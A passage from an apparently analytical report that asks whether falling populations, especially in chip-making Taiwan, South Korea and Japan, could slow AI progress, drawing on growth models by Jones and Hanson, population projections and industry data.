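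The formula cannot give a number for chips because nobody knows the ratio α/β for chip-making, and a small change in the ratio changes the threshold enormously. A ratio of 15 would require 1.8 million people and a ratio of 20 would require 270 million. Chip-making also involves thousands of skills, many of which only a few hundred people practise. In Henrich's model, a pool of 500 people would gradually lose any skill with a ratio above about 6.8, yet specialists in such small fields keep improving their methods.

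They can do this because engineers run experiments, measure the results and keep what works, instead of relying on copying and luck. In Henrich's model, if learners can usually improve on what they copy, α is negative and skill rises in a population of any size. He thought this was rare in the societies he studied, where people had already found most of the obvious improvements, but industrial research depends on it.

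Writing also reduces the losses, though less than one might expect. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser from published descriptions. None succeeded without personal contact with someone who had already built one. The American government had similar trouble with Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads. It stopped production, kept few records and lost most of the experienced staff. When it needed more in the 2000s, engineers spent years failing to reproduce it. They eventually found that modern purification removed an essential impurity that had been present in the original ingredients.

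Intel has long built new chip factories as exact copies of a working one, down to details that seem irrelevant, because its engineers cannot be sure which details matter. If everyone who knew how to run the most advanced factories died or retired, their successors would probably need years of trial and error, even with complete manuals. But they would know that the task was possible and would still have the older factories, so they would recover much faster than the Tasmanians could have.

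Machines also preserve skills. A lithography machine prints the same pattern even if its operator could not have designed it, and people can copy software without loss. Trained AI models are software too, so expertise that a model has learned would not disappear when its human teachers retired. But this depends on people or machines that can repair and replace the hardware.

Specialisation lets people become very good at a narrow task, but it can leave an entire industry dependent on a small group. ASML's most advanced lithography machines contain about 100,000 parts, and the company buys from thousands of suppliers. A wave of retirements or a disaster at one of these suppliers could stop production while the world's population was still in the billions.

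Trade makes such narrow specialisation possible. Taiwan has about 23 million people and the Netherlands about 18 million, and neither could sustain its part of the chip industry without the other and many more countries. Their effective N is most of the industrial world. A breakdown in trade could therefore isolate them as the rising sea isolated Tasmania, but within months and without any fall in population.

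### Estimates for modern industry

Nobody seems to have carefully calculated the smallest population that could sustain modern industry. The best-known estimate comes from the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, who suggested between 100 million and one billion people in a 2010 blog post about space colonies, much of which is reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. He guessed that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists. Industry also needs people to mine and process dozens of materials, and universities to train replacements. A field with only 500 practitioners must train about 20 new ones a year, plus extras to cover dropouts.

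Such an argument needs a count of the specialities, which Stross did not provide. If modern industry had 10,000 fields of 500 people each, it would need five million specialists. With 100,000 fields, it would need 50 million. One person can also cover several fields, though less well, and automation can replace some specialists. Stross based his upper figure of one billion on the approximate population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, according to his explanation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). These regions did support modern industry, but fewer people might also be able to.

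The economist John Quiggin (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, also uses real economies to estimate how many people a modern economy needs. The rich countries of the OECD produced nearly everything a modern economy needed in the second half of the twentieth century, and had fewer than a billion people until 1980. For the present day, he starts with the United States, where trade is only about 20% of output, and puts its population at 400 million. He adds 100 million foreign workers and family members to supply its imports and another 100 million to supply those people, for a total of about 600 million. This is a little high, because the American population is closer to 340 million.

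A more serious problem is that the value of imports is a poor measure of how hard they are to replace. A country could import very little by value and still be unable to make a computer without those imports. The OECD comparison is better in this respect, but the industry made much simpler chips in 1980.

*Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) reports Jean-Marc Salotti's calculation that 110 people could sustain a settlement in space. His standard was whether the settlers would have enough working hours to meet their own needs, which is much less demanding than manufacturing advanced processors.

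| Estimate | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Salotti | 110 | Hours of work needed to sustain a space settlement |
| Stross, lower figure | 100 million | A rough guess at the specialists industry needs |
| Quiggin, from the United States | 600 million | Americans plus the people who supply their imports |
| Quiggin, from the OECD | Under 1 billion | Population of the rich countries before 1980 |
| Stross, upper figure | 1 billion | Population of the main industrial regions in 2010 |

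The largest of these figures is about nine million times the smallest. Only the last four concern an economy anything like today's, and those are informal estimates from blog posts. They suggest that a billion people would probably be enough to support an advanced economy, since fewer did so in the recent past, but they do not show that industry would fail with 100 million.

A shrinking population would probably also lose its best technology gradually. An advanced chip factory costs about $20 billion, which is $2.50 for each of eight billion people. With one billion people the cost would be $20 each, and with 100 million it would be $200. The cost per person of designing chips and training specialists would rise in the same way. At some point people might settle for older chips, although a smaller population would also need fewer chips. The economist Tyler Cowen's "seat-of-the-pants" guess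 on Marginal Revolution was that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from the richer countries, they would be about 15% poorer. That would be a severe loss, but an economy that much poorer could still do research.

No projection based on falling birth rates brings the world near these numbers soon. The demographer Dean Spears gave Quiggin a projection in which the population halves every century after 2100, reaching one billion around 2400. At that rate it would reach 100 million around 2730. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) assumes that fertility eventually settles at 1.35 children per woman, and his table implies about 100 million people by 2400. In his most extreme case, fertility everywhere falls to 0.6, below even South Korea's recent rate, and the population reaches 100 million around 2220.

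Even that date is almost two centuries away, and it assumes that nothing raises birth rates before then. The feedback loop in AI research may close within a few years, so a population too small to make chips could prevent an intelligence explosion only if something else delayed it for centuries first. A catastrophe could cut the population much sooner, but it would also destroy factories and trade, which would probably stop chip-making before a shortage of people did. Falling birth rates could leave fewer people to do research long before anyone forgot how to make a chip.

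## Growth models of a shrinking world population

Economists have modelled how much a falling population would slow the search for new ideas. Population growth is also a precedent for how an intelligence explosion could end, since it was a runaway process until birth rates fell.

### The population explosion that ended

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. A population that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, but they found that humanity had been doubling faster and faster. Their curve is

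N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ (tau) is the number of years left until a date near the end of 2026. The exponent is almost 1, so the population doubles when the time left halves, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's series of ever faster computers follows the same pattern. At τ = 0 the population becomes infinite. The paper's full title names the day as Friday 13 November 2026, which was partly a joke, since the margin of error was more than five years either way. But the curve typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7%.

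| Start of year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | About 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The real population stayed slightly ahead of the curve for more than thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted date. It fell behind soon afterwards.

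Von Foerster and colleagues argued that population growth accelerated because people can communicate and work together, so a larger population copes better with nature. The economist Michael Kremer later argued that it accelerated because more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. An intelligence explosion would involve the same kind of feedback, with AI systems in place of people.

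Falling fertility broke the loop. The average woman had about four children in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 today, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and wanted societies to reduce family size to just above two children, perhaps through laws or taxes. Most countries have since reached that level or gone below it without forcing anyone.

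So falling birth rates have arguably stopped one runaway process already, well short of any physical limit, but they are a weak precedent for AI. The population feedback loop depended on parents turning extra food and income into extra children, and they chose to have fewer as they grew richer. An AI company will usually run more copies of its model if it can do so profitably. The population loop was also slow enough to give families a generation or more to change their habits, since the world's population took more than 35 years to double even at its fastest.

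### Jones's ceiling on knowledge

The economist Charles Jones studied what happens to knowledge when the number of people falls. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses the idea production function with population N in place of research effort R, on the assumption that everyone occasionally has new ideas while working. The growth rate of knowledge is then

(dA/dt) / A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

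where α is a constant. Suppose the population shrinks at a steady rate η (eta), so that N = N₀ × e^(−ηt), where N₀ is today's population. Putting this into the equation and moving everything that contains A to the left gives

A^(β−1) dA = α × N₀^λ × e^(−ληt) dt.

Integrating both sides from today, when knowledge is A₀, to time t gives

(A^β − A₀^β) / β = [α × N₀^λ / (λη)] × (1 − e^(−ληt)).

Today's growth rate is g = α × N₀^λ × A₀^(−β). Multiplying both sides by β and dividing by A₀^β therefore gives

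(A/A₀)^β = 1 + [βg / (λη)] × (1 − e^(−ληt)).

As the years pass, e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero, so knowledge approaches a ceiling:

final knowledge / today's knowledge = (1 + βg / (λη))^(1/β).

Case studies of research productivity suggest that β is about 3 for the whole economy if λ is 1. Suppose knowledge grows by 1% a year now and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year. Then βg/(λη) is 6, and knowledge would level off at about 1.9 times today's level (the cube root of 7). Half of the gain would come in the first 86 years.

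The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If it shrinks by 0.5% a year and λ is 1, all its future research adds up to 200 years of work by today's population.

| β | λ | Final knowledge if population shrinks 0.5% a year | Final knowledge if it shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.9 times today's | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
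| 0 (ideas never get harder to find) | 1 | 7.4 times | 2.7 times |

The last row uses the form that the formula takes as β approaches zero, e^(g/(λη)).

Population decline causes little of the slowdown in knowledge growth in the first century. With β at 3, λ at 1 and a population decline of 0.5% a year, knowledge would reach 1.50 times today's level after 100 years. With a constant population it would still reach only 1.59 times, because ideas get harder to find in either case. The gap widens later. With a constant population, knowledge would pass 1.9 times today's level after 200 years and keep growing, though ever more slowly.

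In Jones's model, knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a steady rate, as some researchers think it did in Tasmania, living standards would eventually fall.

### The Empty Planet and the Expanding Cosmos

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book about falling fertility. Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. In the opposite outcome, the Expanding Cosmos, a growing population keeps finding new ideas, and population and incomes both rise exponentially. Fertility in the two outcomes may differ by less than one child per woman. Jones observes that families see nothing special about having just over or just under two children, although the world's long-run growth depends on the difference.

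In a second version of the model, parents choose how much time to spend raising children. They consider their own family's happiness but not the ideas their children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. With Jones's parameter values, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year when it would ideally grow by 1.16%. Subsidies for parents could close the gap.

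They would have to come before the growth of knowledge slows to about 0.1% a year. After that, an extra person adds so little to what people already know that even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. If knowledge is growing at 2% a year when the population starts to decline, its growth takes about 260 years to slow that much.

Jones says the results are not a forecast and names three developments that could overturn them. AI could produce ideas in place of people, medicine could reduce deaths until the population grew despite low fertility, or groups with large families could come to make up most of humanity.

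### Hanson's innovation pause

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues more strongly that innovation "grinds to a halt" when the world economy contracts. Growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, and he infers that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the economy. If the economy shrank to a tenth of its peak, people would find at most a tenth as many innovations each year.

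He expects other changes to make this worse. Growing economies invest in large factories and complicated systems because they can spread the fixed cost over more customers. A shrinking economy would cut back on such investments and patch old systems instead of replacing them. Its workers would also be older and have more retired people to support. Innovation would not recover until the economy had regained its former size, and perhaps not even then if people had lost the habit of innovating.

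One reader objected that a tenth as much innovation is still innovation, so "halt" is the wrong word. Hanson answered that each new decade of a shrinking economy adds a smaller fraction to everything people have done before, and that this fraction approaches zero. This is true in the long run, and Jones's model gives the same result, but the slowdown is gradual and takes generations.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how much progress would come first. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until it peaks, and then halves every H years forever. The shrinking economy's total future output is proportional to H. An economy that kept growing for T years would produce a total proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1). Setting the two equal gives

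T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

So everything people invent during the endless decline adds up to only T more years of normal growth. Hanson puts the peak 30 years away and sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980. He takes H from population.

| Children per woman | Years for the population to halve | Innovation still to come, in years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
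| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |

These estimates are slightly too high, because a real economy would slow before it peaked. Hanson concludes that the world should expect at most a century's worth of innovation, and perhaps only half that, before a pause that could last many centuries.

He makes one exception, for the case where people build human-level AI cheaply enough before the decline gets too deep. Machines can then replace the missing workers, and growth can continue. He thinks meeting this deadline would be "quite a challenge" and warns that policies to slow AI would make it harder.

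Hanson's own figures suggest there is plenty of time. The remaining innovation in his table is roughly comparable to everything that has happened in computing since the first general-purpose electronic computers began to work eighty years ago. METR's finding that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic also makes the deadline look much easier to meet than he expected.

### Whether fewer people means fewer researchers

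Jones and Hanson both tie research to the total number of people or the size of the economy. But only about one person in a thousand works full-time as a researcher. Raising that share to one in a hundred would offset 460 years of population decline at 0.5% a year. The new recruits would probably be less talented on average than existing researchers, although many talented people never get the chance to do research. Jones calls the search for them "finding new Einsteins" in a passage quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. He asks how many researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors.

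One of Hanson's readers made a related objection, that better institutions could produce more innovation than today's do, even with a tenth of the people. Hanson had already argued that governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation, with little success. The reader may still be right, but nobody has yet shown how to design such institutions.

These reserves can keep R from falling for a long time, but they cannot make it grow forever, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%. According to the same page, American incomes have grown by 2% a year since the 1950s, and temporary changes of this kind account for about 1.7 percentage points of that.

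More education has a similar limit. Jones finds that better education could make up for a shrinking population indefinitely only if each generation's schooling added to the last generation's skills at exactly the right rate. In practice, every child starts from nothing, and sixteen years of schooling brings each generation to about the same level. Sending more people to university can therefore give a country a large one-time gain, but not continuing growth.

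Some evidence suggests that low birth rates speed up innovation. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, find that countries and regions with lower birth rates have more patents for labour-saving technology and faster productivity growth. They attribute this to a shortage of young workers, which gives firms a reason to automate. To test whether the shortage is the cause, they compare countries that lost different numbers of people in the Second World War.

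Their evidence does not refute Jones, because a country with few children can adopt ideas from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. But it makes population decline look even less likely to stop AI. If employers respond to a shortage of young workers by buying machines that replace them, an ageing world will spend more on AI.

### When the world's population will peak

In the United Nations' current central projection, published in July 2024, the world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to about 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% in the UN's projections a decade earlier.

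The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the decline to begin much sooner. They think humanity probably fell below replacement fertility for the first time in 2026. The world's replacement level is slightly above the 2.1 children per woman usual in rich countries, because more girls die young in poor ones. According to Red Star News (2026), a Chinese news outlet, their model projects that the population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. The population will keep growing until then because people born when birth rates were higher are still having children.

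One study separated the fertility of 236 countries and territories since 1950 into a trend common to all of them and an individual trend for each. The common trend peaked in 1978 and has declined since. Fertility is now driven down by the individual trends, of which 219 are falling and none has levelled off. It has recently fallen most in poor and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, so high fertility in poor countries can no longer be relied on to offset low fertility in rich ones.

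| Projection | Peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 billion in 2100 |
| IIASA, central scenario | Around 2080 | 2.4% lower by 2100, then 4.2 billion by 2300 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9.0 billion in 2056 | Decline, with little recovery in fertility |

The third set of figures comes from *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), published by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. It describes four scenarios, in which the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. In the central scenario, fertility everywhere settles at 1.75 children per woman. The population then falls by about 0.43% a year between 2100 and 2300, close to the rate in the worked example of Jones's formula.

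A forecast that far ahead depends on whether fertility recovers. Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that even without a disaster, humanity will begin to shrink within the lifetime of children alive today if people go on having families of the size now normal in most of the world. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound, from some women who are postponing births. Their long-run guesses are about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe. Only very religious societies might stay near 1.8.

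They also explain why fertility can fall so easily. Each woman has a whole number of children, so a few different decisions change the average a great deal. Imagine ten women who would have 18 children between them. If two of them, who would have had two and three children, have none instead, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3. Nothing in an economy automatically pushes it back to the replacement level of 2.1.

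Large families in a few groups are the best reason to expect an eventual recovery. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group of a million people kept up that rate and almost all the children survived and stayed, it would pass a billion within six generations. Many children leave such groups, and the groups' fertility may fall, but over several centuries even one group that avoided both could reverse the decline.

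### AI in place of missing researchers

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick accept that AI could change all of this. In the idea production function, it does so by adding to R. Suppose people and AI both contribute to research effort, with people given a weight a between 0 and 1:

R = H^a × M^(1−a)

Here H is the number of human researchers, M is the amount of AI research effort, and a is the weight on human researchers. If H shrinks by 0.5% a year and M grows 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill's paper estimated, R keeps growing unless a is above 0.998. Even if a were 0.99, R would grow by about 2.7% a year.

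This formula assumes that extra AI can always at least partly make up for fewer people. If some steps still needed a person, the number of people doing them could limit the speed of progress. But the leading AI companies employ only a few thousand technical staff, and a world with half as many people could still supply that many.

AI therefore only has to make researchers more productive to offset the effect of population decline. Doubling each researcher's productivity raises R as much as doubling the number of researchers, so it would offset 139 years of decline at 0.5% a year. Cotra roughly estimates that AI has already made researchers at Anthropic several times as productive.

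### Decades against months

AI capability is growing far faster than population can shrink. The time horizons on METR's original chart double about every four months, while the earliest of these projections puts the population peak thirty years away. Even if doubling took three years, nine times slower, the horizons would still double ten times before the peak, a thousandfold increase.

After the peak, the number of researchers would also change slowly. Jones's formula can be used to estimate the effect on AI research alone. Suppose methods improve threefold a year at today's level of effort, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, and AI does none of the research. With a constant number of researchers, a tenfold improvement takes about 8.2 years. If the number began shrinking today by 0.5% a year, the same improvement would take only about a month longer.

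The values of λ and β are invented, but the result does not depend much on them, because a workforce that shrinks by 0.5% a year is only 4% smaller after eight years. Falling birth rates can affect progress that takes centuries, such as the growth of living standards in Jones's model, but not changes that happen within years.

### What would let demography act first

Population decline could prevent an intelligence explosion only if something else held AI back for several generations. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose might last ten to twenty years, which is too short to reach even the earliest projected population peak. If the population peaked at 9.0 billion in 2056 and then fell by 0.5% a year, it would not drop to half of today's level until about 2210. In IIASA's central scenario, this happens around 2300. If fertility fell to 1.05 everywhere, it would happen by about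 2090, given Hanson's halving time of 30 years.

The ban would also have to cover the use of today's models, which would otherwise keep making researchers in every field more productive. Governments and companies would have to keep the share of people doing research roughly constant, even as slowing progress gave them more reason to raise it. Fertility would have to stay low in every large group for centuries.

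Even if all this happened, the ban would cause most of the delay. Suppose it stopped all AI research for 200 years. By 2226 the population would be a little under half of today's. With the same invented β of 1, a tenfold improvement that would take about eight years today would then take about 12 years if λ is 0.5, or 18 years if λ is 1, so the smaller population would add between four and ten years.

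That calculation assumes the researchers would still have chips. Hanson expects a shrinking economy to abandon large fixed investments, and chip factories are among the largest. If advanced chip-making ended during the ban, later generations would first have to rebuild the industry, which could take decades. Population decline would then matter most in the few places that make chips, where births have already fallen much further than in the world as a whole.

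## Chip-making countries with falling populations

Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply much of the hardware that AI runs on, and all three have very low birth rates. TSMC makes most of its advanced processors in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors, and Japanese companies supply much of the world's silicon, light-sensitive chemicals and chip-making equipment. If falling birth rates can slow AI by reducing the supply of chips, the first signs should appear in these countries, long before the world's population peaks.

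### Births and workers

Taiwan's total fertility rate fell from 0.885 in 2024 to 0.695 in 2025, the sharpest drop on record (Taipei Times, 2026). If the rate stayed at that level, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. Taiwan had 107,812 births in 2025, about 18,000 fewer than in the government's worst case (Taipei Times, 2026). Officials expect only about 94,000 in 2026.

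South Korea's fertility rate rose from 0.75 to 0.80 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The recovery began in 2024. KIHASA, a Korean research institute, links it to growth in the number of women in their early thirties and perhaps to marriages postponed during the pandemic. Births were still rising in early 2026, but part of the increase may be temporary because the women now in their early thirties belong to an unusually large generation.

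Japan's fertility rate fell to a record low of 1.14, with 671,236 births, according to *Baby Decline*. The October 2025 census counted 123.05 million people, 2.5% fewer than five years before, and the decline is accelerating, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin June 25, 2026*.

| | Children per woman, 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | Official projection | Average change per year |
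|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.695 | 15.8 million (2026) | 5.1 million (2075) | −2.3% |
| South Korea | 0.80 | 36.7 million (2022) | 16.6 million (2072) | −1.6% |
| Japan | 1.14 | 74.0 million (2023) | 45.4 million (2070) | −1.0% |

The Taiwanese figures are based on the government's August 2026 projection, which Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population projected to nearly halve by 2075* (2026) summarises. By 2075, more than half of Taiwan's people would be 65 or older. The South Korean projection comes from the national statistics office, as The Korea Times (2025) reported.

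These projections may be too optimistic. Japan's 2023 projection assumes a fertility rate of 1.36 in 2070, well above today's. It showed births staying above 700,000 until 2043, according to ABS-CBN News, but they fell below that in 2024. But such errors will matter little to chip companies for the next two decades, because everyone who could start work before the mid-2040s has already been born. Taiwan's projection puts its working-age population at about 11.5 million in 2045, 27% smaller than now.

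### What has happened to the chip makers

Taiwan's chip companies complain of a shortage of workers. At the opening of a science park in June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that "what we still lack most is talent", according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor firms boost hiring, broaden talent search* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chip companies advertised an average of 47,000 jobs a month in 2026, over 20% more than a year earlier. TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Semiconductor Job Openings Surge as AI Demand Grows* reports more than a dozen vacancies per eligible job seeker for some kinds of work.

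But the industry is growing very fast. TSMC's annual report for 2025 gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion Taiwan dollars) | 2,894 | 3,809 | +32% |
| Research and development (billion Taiwan dollars) | 204 | 246 | +21% |

Revenue growth overstates output growth, since a company can also earn more by raising prices or selling a more expensive mix of chips. Still, TSMC began mass production of its newest generation of chips in 2025 as planned, and it expects to spend close to $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. That spending suggests TSMC expects to be able to staff new factories.

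The United States faces a similar shortage, although its population is not shrinking. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, cites an estimate that American chip makers will be short 59,000 to 146,000 technicians and engineers by 2029. This suggests that the boom in demand explains most of Taiwan's shortage too, although low birth rates must make it harder to fix.

Other Taiwanese employers have more trouble hiring than TSMC. *Taiwan manufacturers put 78.9% of new investment into machines as hiring fails* (Shu, 2026) describes car-parts makers and other traditional manufacturers that struggle to hire and keep skilled workers while chips and AI servers lift the economy. TSMC, the island's most profitable company, can outbid them. It has more than 90,000 employees and spends an average of about $136,000 a year on each one's pay and benefits, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average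 Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. Even if all of them worked in Taiwan, they would make up only 0.6% of the working-age population, and the same number would make up 0.8% in 2045. A shrinking workforce is therefore likely to hurt restaurants, building firms and older factories well before it hurts TSMC.

Taiwan is also trying to increase its supply of workers. The government has eased work permits for foreigners and aims to train 60,000 integrated-circuit specialists by 2030 (Han, *Taiwan aims to train 60,000 IC specialists by 2030*, 2026). More than 19,000 students have enrolled in semiconductor courses that TSMC runs with 19 universities. People are also working to older ages. The number of employed Taiwanese aged 65 or over passed 500,000 in March 2026, about twice the figure for 2015 (Focus Taiwan, *Elderly workforce grows as Taiwan settles in as super-aged society*, 2026).

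Machines already do much of the work in a chip factory. TSMC is extending the automated system that carries wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, to connect separate factory areas. It also uses AI to schedule equipment and look for defects, and is introducing more robots. TSMC says most of this is meant to raise capacity and quality, and it would probably have done it even if workers were plentiful.

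TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona and has also expanded into Kumamoto in Japan and Dresden in Germany. It is probably not doing this mainly to find young workers, since Japan would be an odd choice for that. Focus Taiwan attributes the industry's expansion overseas to geopolitical risk, and TSMC says most of its production and research will stay in Taiwan. The foreign plants still provide some insurance against a shortage of workers in Taiwan, though at first they add to it, because experienced Taiwanese engineers have to help set them up.

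South Korea's chip makers have also grown while the workforce shrank. SK Hynix doubled its sales in 2024 to a record 66 trillion won, helped by demand for AI memory and recovery from a slump the year before.

Japan's share of world chip sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019. Its working-age population was only about 14% below its 1995 peak by then, which is far too small a drop to explain the loss. Competition from South Korea and Taiwan, and Japanese companies' slowness to separate chip design from manufacturing, are better explanations.

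### Low birth rates and economic growth

The chip industry might be an exception, protected by high pay, so studies of whole economies give a broader test. The largest, by Acemoglu and his colleagues, compared countries over seventy years and local labour markets within the United States. Where the birth rate was lower by one birth per 100 people, output per working-age adult was about 22% higher 40 years later and 29% higher after 60 years, according to MIT's summary of the study. These gains made up for the smaller number of workers, so total output did not fall.

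Other findings fit the view that a shortage of young workers leads firms to automate. Countries with lower birth rates moved towards high-tech exports, and areas of the United States with lower birth rates moved towards industries that do more research. The data did not support several rival explanations, such as more women taking jobs or parents and schools spending more on each child.

The Second World War helps separate the effect of fewer people from that of fewer young people. Military deaths fell mostly on young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. Output per person was later higher in countries with more military deaths and lower in those with more civilian deaths. The second result suggests that a smaller population is no advantage in itself, but heavy civilian losses usually came with bombing and occupation, which could themselves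 have lowered output.

This evidence mostly concerns countries whose birth rates fell from high levels to moderate ones. Worldwide, there were 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 and 1.71 in 2025. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each have about 0.5 births per 100 people, so their birth rates could not fall by another full point. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues at birth rates this low.

A second study looked only at countries whose total population had fallen. Sixteen of the 19 were in the former Soviet bloc, and the others were Japan, Italy and Portugal. *Depopulation Fears Are Overblown*, an essay that describes the study, reports that output per person grew faster than the world average in most of these countries. Real wages rose, and unemployment fell more often than it rose. The study then estimated the long-run relationship between population size and output per person across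 all the countries, while letting the short-run relationship differ by country. It found that population size had almost no long-run effect.

The choice of countries weakens this result. Most of the 16 were recovering from the collapse of communism. They opened to trade, adopted Western technology and in many cases joined the European Union, any of which could have raised incomes despite falling populations. Many of the people they lost had emigrated, and some sent money home. The study also measured incomes and jobs, which can improve for decades in a country that invents very little.

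Japan is a better test, because it was already rich and technologically advanced when its workforce began to shrink. In *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao compared rich economies by output per working-age adult instead of output per person. Between 1998 and 2019, output per working-age adult grew by 31.9% in Japan and 29.5% in the United States. Much of Japan's apparent stagnation therefore came from having fewer people of working age. The measure overstates Japan's growth somewhat, because it includes what people over 64 produce but does not count them as working-age adults, and many older Japanese work. The result also depends on starting in 1998, after the worst years that followed Japan's financial crash. Like the other two studies, this one cannot show what would have happened if the rest of the world had been shrinking too.

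Other research finds that ageing slows growth. The policy writer Brink Lindsey cites a 2019 study of regions in rich countries, which found that regions ageing 10 percentage points faster than their national average had productivity growth 1.5 percentage points lower. He also cites an American study in which a 10% rise in the share of people aged 60 or over reduced output per person by 5.5%. By that estimate, ageing reduced annual American growth by 0.3 percentage points between 1980 and 2010. Some of the loss occurs because retired people count in the population but produce little, though the study attributed most of it to lower productivity.

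Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Acemoglu and his colleagues measured effects four to six decades after a change in birth rates, which gives firms a long time to develop and install machines. An economy could suffer from ageing for some years before automation offsets the harm. Even if the pessimistic American estimate is right, a loss of 0.3 percentage points a year is very small compared with TSMC's 32% growth in 2025.

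### When a shortage of people could limit chips

Population decline is not noticeably limiting AI hardware now. It raises wages and slows hiring, but production and research spending have both grown quickly. By a rough calculation, the direct effect would be small even if employers did nothing to adapt. If Taiwan's chip workforce shrank along with its working-age population, by about 1.6% a year until 2045, and the world's supply of AI compute grew more slowly by the same proportion, the 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute estimated in MacAskill's paper would become 2.46-fold.

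The shortage of young workers could become serious in the 2040s, when today's small generations reach working age. The number of 18-year-olds in Taiwan will drop below 200,000 in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. In 2044 it will be about 94,000, if officials are right about births in 2026 and few families move in or out. If Taiwan trains its 60,000 chip specialists over four years, it will need 15,000 people a year, which is 7.5% of an age group of 200,000 but 16% of one of 94,000. Attracting and training that large a share would be very hard, since other industries, hospitals and the armed forces will need young people too.

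Most of those recruits would finish university in the late 2040s. By then Taiwan could have automated more of the work or moved more of it abroad, so the late 2040s are closer to the earliest plausible date for a binding shortage than to the most likely one. Even that early date is about twenty years after the feedback loop in AI research may close.

Immigration at the rates governments now expect cannot fill the gap for a whole economy. South Korea's statistics office projects that the number of working-age citizens will fall by 9.5 million between 2022 and 2042, while the number of working-age foreigners will rise by about 0.9 million, according to Daum's *Korea’s working-age population to fall by 10 million in 2042*. The increase replaces less than a tenth of the loss. But a few tens of thousands of foreign engineers would make a large difference to a chip company.

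Chip-making countries with falling populations will probably be able to recruit workers abroad, sell to more customers each year and use other countries' discoveries for decades, because the world's population is still growing. Daum's *Korea's population to shrink by a third over next 50 years* reports a projection in which South Korea loses about 30% of its people while the world's population grows by 25%. Taiwan's TSMC had 534 customers in 2025, and it prints their designs with lithography machines from the Netherlands.

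If the population fell in every country, there would be no such reserve. Each engineer who moved to Taiwan would leave another country with one fewer, and there would be no larger younger generation to replace them.

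## The Great Depression, the dot-com crash and the AI winters

Population decline would take decades to reduce the number of researchers, but an economic slump can do it within months by cutting off their funding. Past slumps have not had a consistent effect on technology, however. American companies hired more researchers during the Great Depression, and internet use kept growing after the crash of 2000. AI research went through two long funding shortages, known as AI winters, for reasons that had little to do with the wider economy.

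### The Great Depression

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2020) report in *Crisis Innovation* that US output fell by 26% in the Depression and that almost a third of the country's banks suspended business. Output returned to its 1929 level in 1936, but unemployment, which had peaked at about 25%, was still 9.9% in 1941.

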